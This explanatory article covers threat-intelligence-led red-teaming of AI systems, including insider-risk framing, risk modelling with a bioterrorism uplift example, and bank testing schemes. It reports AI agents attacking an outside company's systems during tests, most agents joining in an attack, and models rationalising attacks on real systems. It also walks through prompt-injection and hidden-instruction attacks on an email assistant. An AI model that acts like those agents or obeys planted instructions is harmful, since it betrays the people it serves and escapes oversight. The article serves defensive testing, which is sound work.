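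Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that governments should treat AI models in sensitive jobs as possible insider threats. An insider threat has authorised access and does harm with it, on purpose or by accident. The email assistant would fit this definition if it sent the customer list to the wrong person, because the company had given it access to the list. Pistillo and colleagues point out that most US insider-threat rules refer only to people, and they want agencies to test, monitor and restrict AI models as well.

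Comparing AI models to human staff is useful because it leads a red team to ask what an agent could do with the permissions it already has. But Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff, which seems too strong.

An agent can be an insider in one organisation and an outsider in another. OpenAI had given its agents access to parts of its research environment, but nobody had authorised them to enter Hugging Face's systems. Insider controls at Hugging Face would have been aimed at its own insiders rather than at OpenAI's agents.

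Agents can also fail together. An employer with 500 staff can reasonably expect most of them to refuse to join a crime and some to report it. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and found that over 90 per cent quickly joined in. Copies of a model have similar tendencies, so having one copy monitor another may provide less protection than having one employee monitor another.

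Human motives are also a poor guide to how AI agents will behave. Insider programmes look for signs such as grievances, and the threat of prison deters some people. Neither has an obvious equivalent for an agent seeking a higher score. Shostack + Associates warn against reading human motives into a model's behaviour. They cite a news report that an agent had left notes for "future versions of itself", when the notes could simply have helped it keep track of its work. METR later found that agents really were writing to each other, so the simpler explanation was incomplete. Still, a threat model is more reliable when it describes what the agent did and what the test rewarded.

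Anthropic similarly concluded that it shouldn't have relied only on what Claude said it believed. In July, it said its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation, an explanation based on the models' written reasoning. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

In one respect, agents are easier to investigate than people. Anthropic restarted its models from particular points in the incidents, changed the evidence in front of them and observed what they did next, which no employer can do with a member of staff. The agents at OpenAI misbehaved during a test, so testing can find some dangerous agents, though a good result can't show that an agent will behave as well in use. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* argues that no test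 before deployment can detect an "agentic insider threat". This is true only because the survey defines such an agent as one that behaves well in every test and misbehaves afterwards.

### Building a threat model without cases

A team can ground a new threat by dividing it into steps, since some of the steps may have evidence even if the whole threat has none. Engineers have long done this for nuclear accidents. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the method to a 1975 study of reactor safety, which estimated the chance of a catastrophe from the chances of smaller failures. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies the same idea to AI. In simplified form:

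*expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds*

The middle term is usually the most complicated, so the team works backwards from the harm, splitting the term into smaller steps until an expert can estimate each one.

The team should then grade the evidence. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue has a scale for this, defined in its *Updates* (2025). A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that lets users sort techniques by these grades.

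For threats without cases, a simpler scale would be "observed", "shown in a test" and "argued". ATLAS has no equivalent of "argued", which is reasonable for a catalogue of techniques that work, but a team considering catastrophes needs one. The team also has to record the conditions behind each grade. For example, agents have now been observed attacking an outside company, but this happened during a test with safeguards off, so it doesn't show that they would do the same in an ordinary product. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal set-up could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym.

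Suppose a developer is worried that a novice working alone could use its model to cause an epidemic. At a very general level, the threat model might look like this:

| Step | Best available evidence | Grade | What would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody decides to attack | Past cases of bioterrorism | Observed, but rare | Investigators find more people making plans |
| The model gives them correct answers that they couldn't otherwise get | Novices with models were about four times as accurate, as Zhang and colleagues found | Shown in a test | Novices with newer search tools do equally well |
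| They can do the laboratory work | Hong and colleagues found no significant increase with mid-2025 models | Tested, but not shown | Clearly more novices succeed with current models |
| They get what they need without being caught | Expert judgement; the laboratory trial supplied the materials | Argued | An audit finds that suppliers' checks are weaker or stronger than expected |
| The attack causes an epidemic | Expert judgement | Argued | New evidence on how fast health authorities would contain an outbreak |

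The threat as a whole is only "argued", because nobody has observed or tested every step. This grade describes the evidence, so it doesn't mean the threat is unlikely or the developer can ignore it. It also shows where more evidence would help most. A new laboratory trial could change the estimate considerably, while another virology quiz would add little.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the size of a similar threat, using historical cases, expert judgement and rates for comparable events. It assumes that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15 to 1 per cent, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.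 With a tenth as many deaths per epidemic and all else equal, the increase would be 1,200 expected deaths a year.

A team can check the estimate because it depends on a stated ability. A rough calculation from the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that the models' effect on the share of novices who completed the core laboratory tasks was between a fall of about ten percentage points and a rise of about seven. A rise of ten points therefore looks unlikely for mid-2025 models, at least among novices working alone for eight weeks, though current models could be different.

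The same trial shows how wrong expert judgement can be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the median forecaster expected 27 per cent of the group with models to succeed and 12 per cent of the group without them. The first forecast was about five times the actual share, and the second was nearly twice. People with a strong record in general forecasting came closer than experts in biosecurity or virology.

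After seeing the results, most forecasters only slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. This may be reasonable, since the trial tested older models and only part of the threat, but such reasons are easy to find after a surprise. Before a trial, a team could commit to, for instance, halving its estimate if the success rate is below 10 per cent. If it then didn't halve the estimate, it would have to explain why.

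Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also mislead. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models treat the steps as independent, although an AI model that helps with one step will often help with others. Suppose a team thinks a new AI model is equally likely to be strong, giving an attacker a 60 per cent chance of success at each of two steps, or weak, giving a 10 per cent chance. The average chance per step is 35 per cent, and multiplying the averages gives about a 12 per cent chance of completing both. The correct figure is 18.5 per cent, because an attacker who gets good help with one step also gets it with the other.

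No team can check its final figure against a history of AI-caused catastrophes the way an insurer can check a flood model against past floods. Jackson and colleagues add that any list of scenarios will be incomplete, so the total is best read as a lower bound. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends that modellers state their confidence in each estimate and update their models as the technology changes.

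These problems matter most to a regulator who wants to set a limit on acceptable risk. A red team mainly needs to decide what to test next, and a ranking may be enough for that. Two risk models could give estimates of expected deaths that differ tenfold and still both rank the laboratory step as the next one to test.

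## Turning threat intelligence into a red-team plan

The company with the email assistant also needs a ranking of tests, and it has better records than a developer worried about epidemics. Sinha and colleagues recommend most of the steps for turning these records into a ranking. Before testing, the red team estimates the value of the AI system's assets and how likely someone is to attack them. It defines an explicit threat model and keeps to it, writes profiles of threat actors based on threat intelligence and telemetry (the usage records of a running system), and tests the most serious and likely threats first. It updates the profiles often. Sinha and colleagues also want AI red teams to adopt cybersecurity's rules of engagement and reporting duties. Their recommendations don't include matching each attacker's methods to the public catalogues ATT&CK and ATLAS, though this is also common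 in cybersecurity.

### What the company could lose

The customer list is the obvious asset. The company could also lose employees' emails, or its paid access to the AI model, which criminals steal and resell. People outside the security team often know best what these things are worth. The sales director, for instance, can estimate what would happen if a competitor had the list.

The plan needs two values for each asset, its value to an attacker and the harm to its owner if it is stolen or lost. In the earlier invented example, the outsider could sell the list for $10,000, which determines whether stealing it is worth the effort. The company might lose $400,000 in legal costs and cancelled contracts, which determines how much it should spend on preventing the theft. The two values can be very different. A file that nobody would buy is unlikely to attract a thief, but losing it by accident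 could still ruin a project.

### Three profiles

The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the European Central Bank's guide to intelligence-led tests of banks, calls for profiles of threat actors that cover their motives, likely targets and methods. Each profile can describe a particular group or a general type of actor. General types are enough for the email assistant, and three seem worth including.

The outsider wants customer data to sell, has no account with the company and can email any employee. Anthropic's September report provides good evidence that attackers have this goal and use stolen credentials, but less evidence that they use hidden instructions.

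A departing employee who wants to take the list to a new job has a valid login, knows what the company calls its files and can query the assistant all day. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), which summarises a year of intelligence-led tests of UK financial firms, includes malicious insiders among the actors that testers most often imitated. This shows that specialists considered insiders a plausible threat to these firms, but not how often insiders steal anything.

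The third actor is a hurried employee who means no harm and asks the assistant to "send the list to Sam". Published intelligence about attackers is little help here, but the company's own telemetry may show how often people recall a message or apologise for sending it to the wrong address.

Telemetry can also improve the outsider's profile. The mail filter's records show how many fake login pages arrived last year and how many reached an inbox. The company can search old emails for white text on a white background to see whether anyone has already tried a hidden instruction. Each claim in a profile should have a source and a date, so the team can later tell which are outdated.

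### Matching methods to the system

*Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes how financial firms use ATT&CK. When they receive intelligence about new payment-fraud malware, they match its methods to catalogue entries such as "Valid Accounts", which covers attackers who log in with real credentials. They can then check which methods their defences cover. The outsider's fake login page would also lead to "Valid Accounts". The hidden instruction belongs under "LLM Prompt Injection" in ATLAS. The shared names make it easier to notice when a new report describes a method already in the plan. The misdirected file has no attacker, so the team has to describe it in its own words.

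The team also has to check whether each method could work on this system. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of instructions written in base64, an encoding that turns text into letters, digits and symbols. A large model may be able to read and obey them, but a small model may not understand them, so testing the small model this way would probably waste time.

This check can add methods as well as remove them. In Microsoft's version of the email example, a scammer's hidden instruction makes the assistant show the user a malicious link. This attack works even if the assistant can't send email, so a company that disabled sending after reading about stolen customer lists would still have to test for it.

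### The order of tests

Sinha and colleagues recommend weighing the size of a risk against its likelihood, but don't prescribe a formula. A simple one, which risk modellers use for catastrophes, is to multiply the number of attempts or uses per year by the chance that each causes a loss and by the size of the loss.

All the numbers in this table are invented. The chances for the outsider's two routes and the error rate for misdirected files are the same as in the earlier examples.

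| Actor | Route | Attempts or uses per year | Chance of a loss each time | Loss each time | Expected loss per year | Order of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Steals a password with a fake login page and asks the assistant for the list | 1 | 30% | $400,000 | $120,000 | 1 |
| Hurried employee | Asks the assistant to send a file, and it goes to the wrong person | 5 million | 0.001% | $1,000 | $50,000 | 2 |
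| Outsider | Hides a handwritten instruction in an email | 1 | 10% | $400,000 | $40,000 | 3 |
| Departing employee | Asks the assistant for a list that it should withhold | 0.1 | 50% | $400,000 | $20,000 | 4 |

Suppose a security company reports that criminals have started selling hidden instructions tuned for the model behind this assistant. In the earlier example, a tuned instruction worked 40 per cent of the time. If the outsider can now buy one cheaply, the expected loss from hidden instructions rises from $40,000 to $160,000, and the test for them moves from third place to first, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

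The team may not fully believe the report, particularly if the security company sells protection against hidden instructions. If the team thinks the report has an even chance of being right, the attack's average chance of success is 25 per cent and the expected loss is $100,000. The hidden instruction then ranks second, after the login page.

### How uncertain the order is

The ranking is rough even without a new report. Suppose each expected loss in the table has a 90 per cent chance of being within a factor of three of the truth. The login page could then cost the company from $40,000 to $360,000 a year, and the departing employee from about $7,000 to $60,000. These ranges overlap, so the threat ranked last could cost more than the one ranked first.

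If the errors are independent and log-normal, so that a threefold overestimate is as likely as a threefold underestimate, the login page is the largest of the four threats about 75 per cent of the time. The misdirected file is larger than the hidden instruction only about 59 per cent of the time. In practice, some errors would be shared. Both of the outsider's routes use the same $400,000 figure, so an error in it would change both expected losses but not their order.

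The team should therefore treat second and third place as a tie and start with whichever is quicker to test. Asking the assistant to write to Sam in a company with three Sams takes a morning, so that test could reasonably come before everything else. The ranking is more useful when expected losses differ widely. A threat with an expected loss of $500 a year can safely wait, even if the estimate is ten times too low.

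### Rules of engagement

Before testing starts, the red team and the company agree on what the team may do. Sinha and colleagues assign duties to each side. The company, as host, defines the scope, the threat actors that matter most and the evidence it wants from the test. It gives good-faith testers reasonable legal protection and lets them publish their findings after a grace period. The red team draws on its experience to help shape the rules, follows them, keeps to the chosen threat models and reports vulnerabilities responsibly. The two sides also decide who will tell other affected organisations about a flaw.

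For the email assistant, the rules might include the following:

- The team may send hidden instructions to ten trial mailboxes and a fake login page to 50 real employees.
- The assistant has access to an invented customer list, so a successful attack exposes nobody's data.
- When playing the outsider, the team may not change the assistant's settings or query it directly without first stealing a password.
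- If real data leaves the company, the team stops and calls a named manager, at any hour.
- The team deletes every password it collects and tells the company which accounts it got into.

The company can authorise attacks on its own mailboxes, but it probably rents the model from an AI developer whose terms may forbid some of these tests. It should ask the developer before testing, because the developer's automatic safeguards might otherwise close the account halfway through.

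Some AI tests need rules that computer network tests don't. If testers have to read disturbing material, for example, Sinha and colleagues recommend limiting their exposure and offering them recovery services.

### Emulating the actors and reporting the harm

During the test, the team works only with what each actor would have. As the outsider, it looks up employees' names and job titles online, sends its emails and checks what arrives at an outside address. It may reword an instruction that fails, but it can't see the assistant's responses.

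Ready-made tools can help if they fit the profile. CSET suggests asking whether a tool accesses the system the way a relevant attacker would, whether testers need to adapt their inputs as they go, and whether the tool would expose sensitive data, such as the company's list, to an outside service. A tool that types prompts directly into the model fails the first check for the outsider.

Suppose the team buys the tuned hidden instructions and tries them on the assistant, which leaks the list in two of 100 attempts. Reporting only the 2 per cent success rate could be falsely reassuring, because the risk also depends on how often an attacker tries. With one attempt a year, the expected loss would be only $8,000, and the hidden instruction would fall to last place. But an outsider who sends one email a week would have about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a year, if each attempt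 is independent. The report should therefore tell managers that a patient outsider would probably get the list, whether anybody noticed the leaks during the test, and which change would stop them.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance for bank tests has a useful list of contents for such a report, including the routes testers took, the targets they reached and failed to reach, what the defenders detected, any help the testers received, and the root causes of successful attacks. Including the failures matters because they show which defences worked.

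Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix hasn't caused new problems. Without this, they argue, red-teaming is merely a performance. The team also uses the results to update the threat model. The 2 per cent figure replaces a guess, and the outsider's profile changes to show that an attacker can send an email every week with little effort. The team could update the profiles every three months, and sooner if a report describes an attack on a similar assistant.

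### How banks do this

The closest existing model comes from finance. Since 2014, UK regulators have used CBEST, a programme in which testers imitate real attacks on financial firms' live systems. The Netherlands started a similar programme, TIBER (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), in 2016, and the ECB published a European version, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has since made such tests compulsory for many large financial firms. These firms must run one at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025).

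The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed EU rules, which follow TIBER-EU closely. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes the UK's arrangements.

| | CBEST in the UK | Tests under DORA in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the intelligence | An accredited outside company that the firm hires | An outside company that the firm hires |
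| Who tests | An accredited outside company that the firm hires | Outside testers or, with permission, the firm's own staff; outsiders at least every third test |
| Who supervises | The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority | The ECB for significant banks, and mostly national authorities for other firms |

In an EU test, the firm first chooses the critical functions to include, such as payments. The intelligence company typically spends about four weeks studying who might attack the firm and what an attacker could find out about it. It then proposes scenarios with different actors and methods, and the firm selects at least three. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks, and the firm's defenders don't know a test is under way. Afterwards, the testers and defenders replay the attack together, and the firm writes a plan for fixing each weakness and its root cause.

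One of the scenarios chosen for these tests may involve a threat that has not yet been seen, which the ECB calls "scenario-X". This feature would suit AI systems, and it is a practical answer to the objection that intelligence covers only past threats, because the firm reserves a limited part of the test for new ones. A company testing the email assistant could base its scenario-X on a group of AI agents that pass instructions to one another through employees' inboxes.

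Bank testers can also get a "leg-up", meaning information or access that the firm gives them when they are stuck. The ECB notes that real attackers may have months to prepare and don't have to obey the law. If the red team failed to steal a password in two weeks, the company could give it one and see whether anybody noticed the team taking the customer list. The ECB advises against leg-ups that switch off security controls or hand over the target itself.

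TIBER, a testing programme run by De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, separates the people who gather the intelligence from the people who attack. Hielkema and Kleijmeer (2019), who worked at DNB, explain in *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing* that testers may favour approaches they have used before, intentionally or not. The same bias seems likely in AI red-teaming, where a team that specialises in prompt injection will easily imagine an attacker who does too. A small company could reduce the problem by having someone outside the red team write the attacker profiles.

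### Whether intelligence-led tests find more

The 13 CBEST tests that the Bank of England summarised in 2025 included 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. The testers often imitated state groups and organised criminals with advanced abilities, but they often exploited basic weaknesses, such as unpatched systems, weak passwords, credentials in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that didn't check who was calling. The Bank had already stressed basic security measures in its 2024 guide to CBEST.

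This fits Sinha and colleagues' argument that attackers take the easiest way in. But it also casts doubt on the value of the intelligence, because an ordinary penetration test would probably find many unpatched systems and weak passwords without a profile of a foreign spy. The count of 469 doesn't resolve that doubt, because it includes no comparison with what ordinary testers would have found in the same firms.

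Regulators' main argument for intelligence-led tests is their scope. The European Commission notes that conventional penetration tests often examine a single system and don't assess a complete attack on a firm's people, processes and technology. The DNB's *TIBER-EU* (2022) distinguishes TIBER from "ordinary" red-teaming by its use of threats specific to the firm. Neither source measures whether these differences in design lead to different results. A long, secret test of the whole firm might find more than a penetration test even if its testers had invented the attacker.

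The evidence for AI is weaker still. Sinha and colleagues base their case on how cyber teams work and on the faults of current AI red-teaming. They report no study comparing intelligence-led AI red-teaming with any other kind, and the bank regulators' documents contain none. It is reasonable to expect a team that knows what attackers do to set better priorities, but nobody cited here has shown how much difference this makes.

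A commentator quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* calls CBEST tests limited assessments of a single point in time, and wants firms to combine them with automated testing and continuous monitoring. This criticism matters more for AI systems, because developers may change the underlying model several times between three-yearly tests. The company could run a full test when it installs the assistant, and automatically repeat the most important attacks after every model change.

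Collecting more intelligence doesn't guarantee a better plan. UK financial firms rated themselves highest at gathering and analysing threat intelligence, and lowest at planning the work and defining what they needed to know. The Bank of England warns that this can leave firms with intelligence that doesn't match their needs. An AI red team could make the same mistake by subscribing to threat reports before deciding what its company most needs to protect.

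### What AI red teams lack

A bank can get threat intelligence from its own network records, commercial suppliers, police alerts and sharing groups for financial firms. The company with the email assistant can see attacks on its own mailboxes, but only the AI developer can see how attackers use the same model elsewhere. A few developers therefore hold much of the useful data on attacks. Anthropic's and Google's public reports help, but each developer decides which cases to disclose.

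After its pilot tests, the Dutch TIBER team started preparing one general account of the threats to the sector, instead of having each firm pay for its own. According to Hielkema and Kleijmeer, this cut costs and made the imitation of attackers more consistent. AI developers could contribute to a similar shared account of the threats to email assistants or coding agents, and each company would only have to add what was specific to its own system.

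Privacy limits how much developers can share. The conversations that best reveal an attacker's methods may include a victim's stolen data, and a filter can also flag innocent people. Banks face a similar problem when intelligence companies collect employees' passwords or search for their personal details. The ECB tells banks to get a legal analysis of what is allowed, and the EU rules require testers and intelligence companies to delete compromised credentials securely. For most red teams, a profile would be enough. To imitate the outsider, a team needs to know that criminals send invoices with hidden instructions every week, but it doesn't need the invoices themselves or the recipients' names.

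Attackers can learn from a profile even if it contains no personal data. If a developer publishes a hidden instruction that works on a popular assistant, anyone can copy it. Developers can't always wait for a fix before publishing, because many AI weaknesses have no complete fix. Sinha and colleagues recommend preparing for longer delays and more coordination in such cases. They also recommend treating an unfixable weakness, such as prompt injection, as a class, and reporting each way of exploiting it separately. A developer could then discuss the class openly while keeping a working example private until it had blocked that example.

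Dutch financial firms share their most sensitive lessons in small, confidential meetings. Hielkema and Kleijmeer found that experts were willing to talk when they met in person with colleagues of similar expertise and controlled what they disclosed. Voluntary participation and the central bank's decision to keep its supervisors out of the tests also helped build trust. AI developers compete openly with one another, so they may find such meetings harder to arrange, though a neutral host would probably help.

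Developers publish what threat intelligence they do share in different forms. Companies also use different names for attackers, such as Anthropic's GTG numbers, so readers must work out which reports concern the same people. The ATLAS catalogue and the FLARE-AI reporting system help organisations describe methods and flaws consistently, but they are less useful for describing attackers. A common profile of people who attack AI systems could start from the ECB's list of what a bank's threat intelligence report must contain, which includes motives, likely targets and complete attack scenarios.

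Outside researchers could fill some of the gaps, but they often have little legal protection. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and others proposed a safe harbour for AI evaluation and red-teaming, so that researchers acting in good faith could test models without fear of losing their accounts or being sued. Sinha and colleagues similarly want hosts to protect testers through research exemptions and bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Banks largely avoid this problem because they hire the testers themselves. If a supplier owns an important system, CBEST lets it join the small group that manages the test. A company that rents its model could ask the AI developer to join in the same way.

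Cost may be the hardest obstacle for small teams. The pilot tests in the Netherlands took six to nine months each. Under the EU rules, an outside test team normally needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two other testers with at least two years each, in addition to the intelligence company's staff. The ECB considers one test every three years normal because of the resources involved. Firms with weak security may not gain much from a test. DNB and Bundesbank's *When Will My Entity Learn the Most from a TIBER Test?* advises firms to have basic security measures in place first, partly so that the test produces a manageable number of findings.

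Regulators have created smaller versions of threat-led testing. The UK introduced a complementary scheme, STAR-FS, in 2024 to bring it to more financial firms. DNB's ART framework lets a firm match the scope of a test to the security measures it already has. For AI, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* proposes public red-teaming exercises to support small and medium-sized businesses. One such exercise in 2024 enrolled 457 people, who tried to make three language models misbehave, for instance by giving harmful advice about food. A public exercise could give a small developer testers it couldn't afford to hire, but somebody would still have to tell them which attackers to imitate.

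A small company can also run a reduced version itself. One person could spend a day reading two or three recent threat reports and writing half a page about each likely actor. A colleague could spend the rest of the week sending hidden instructions to a trial mailbox, trying a fake login page on a few willing employees and asking the assistant for files it should withhold. This would miss a lot, but unlike a list of jailbreak prompts, it would include the fake login page.
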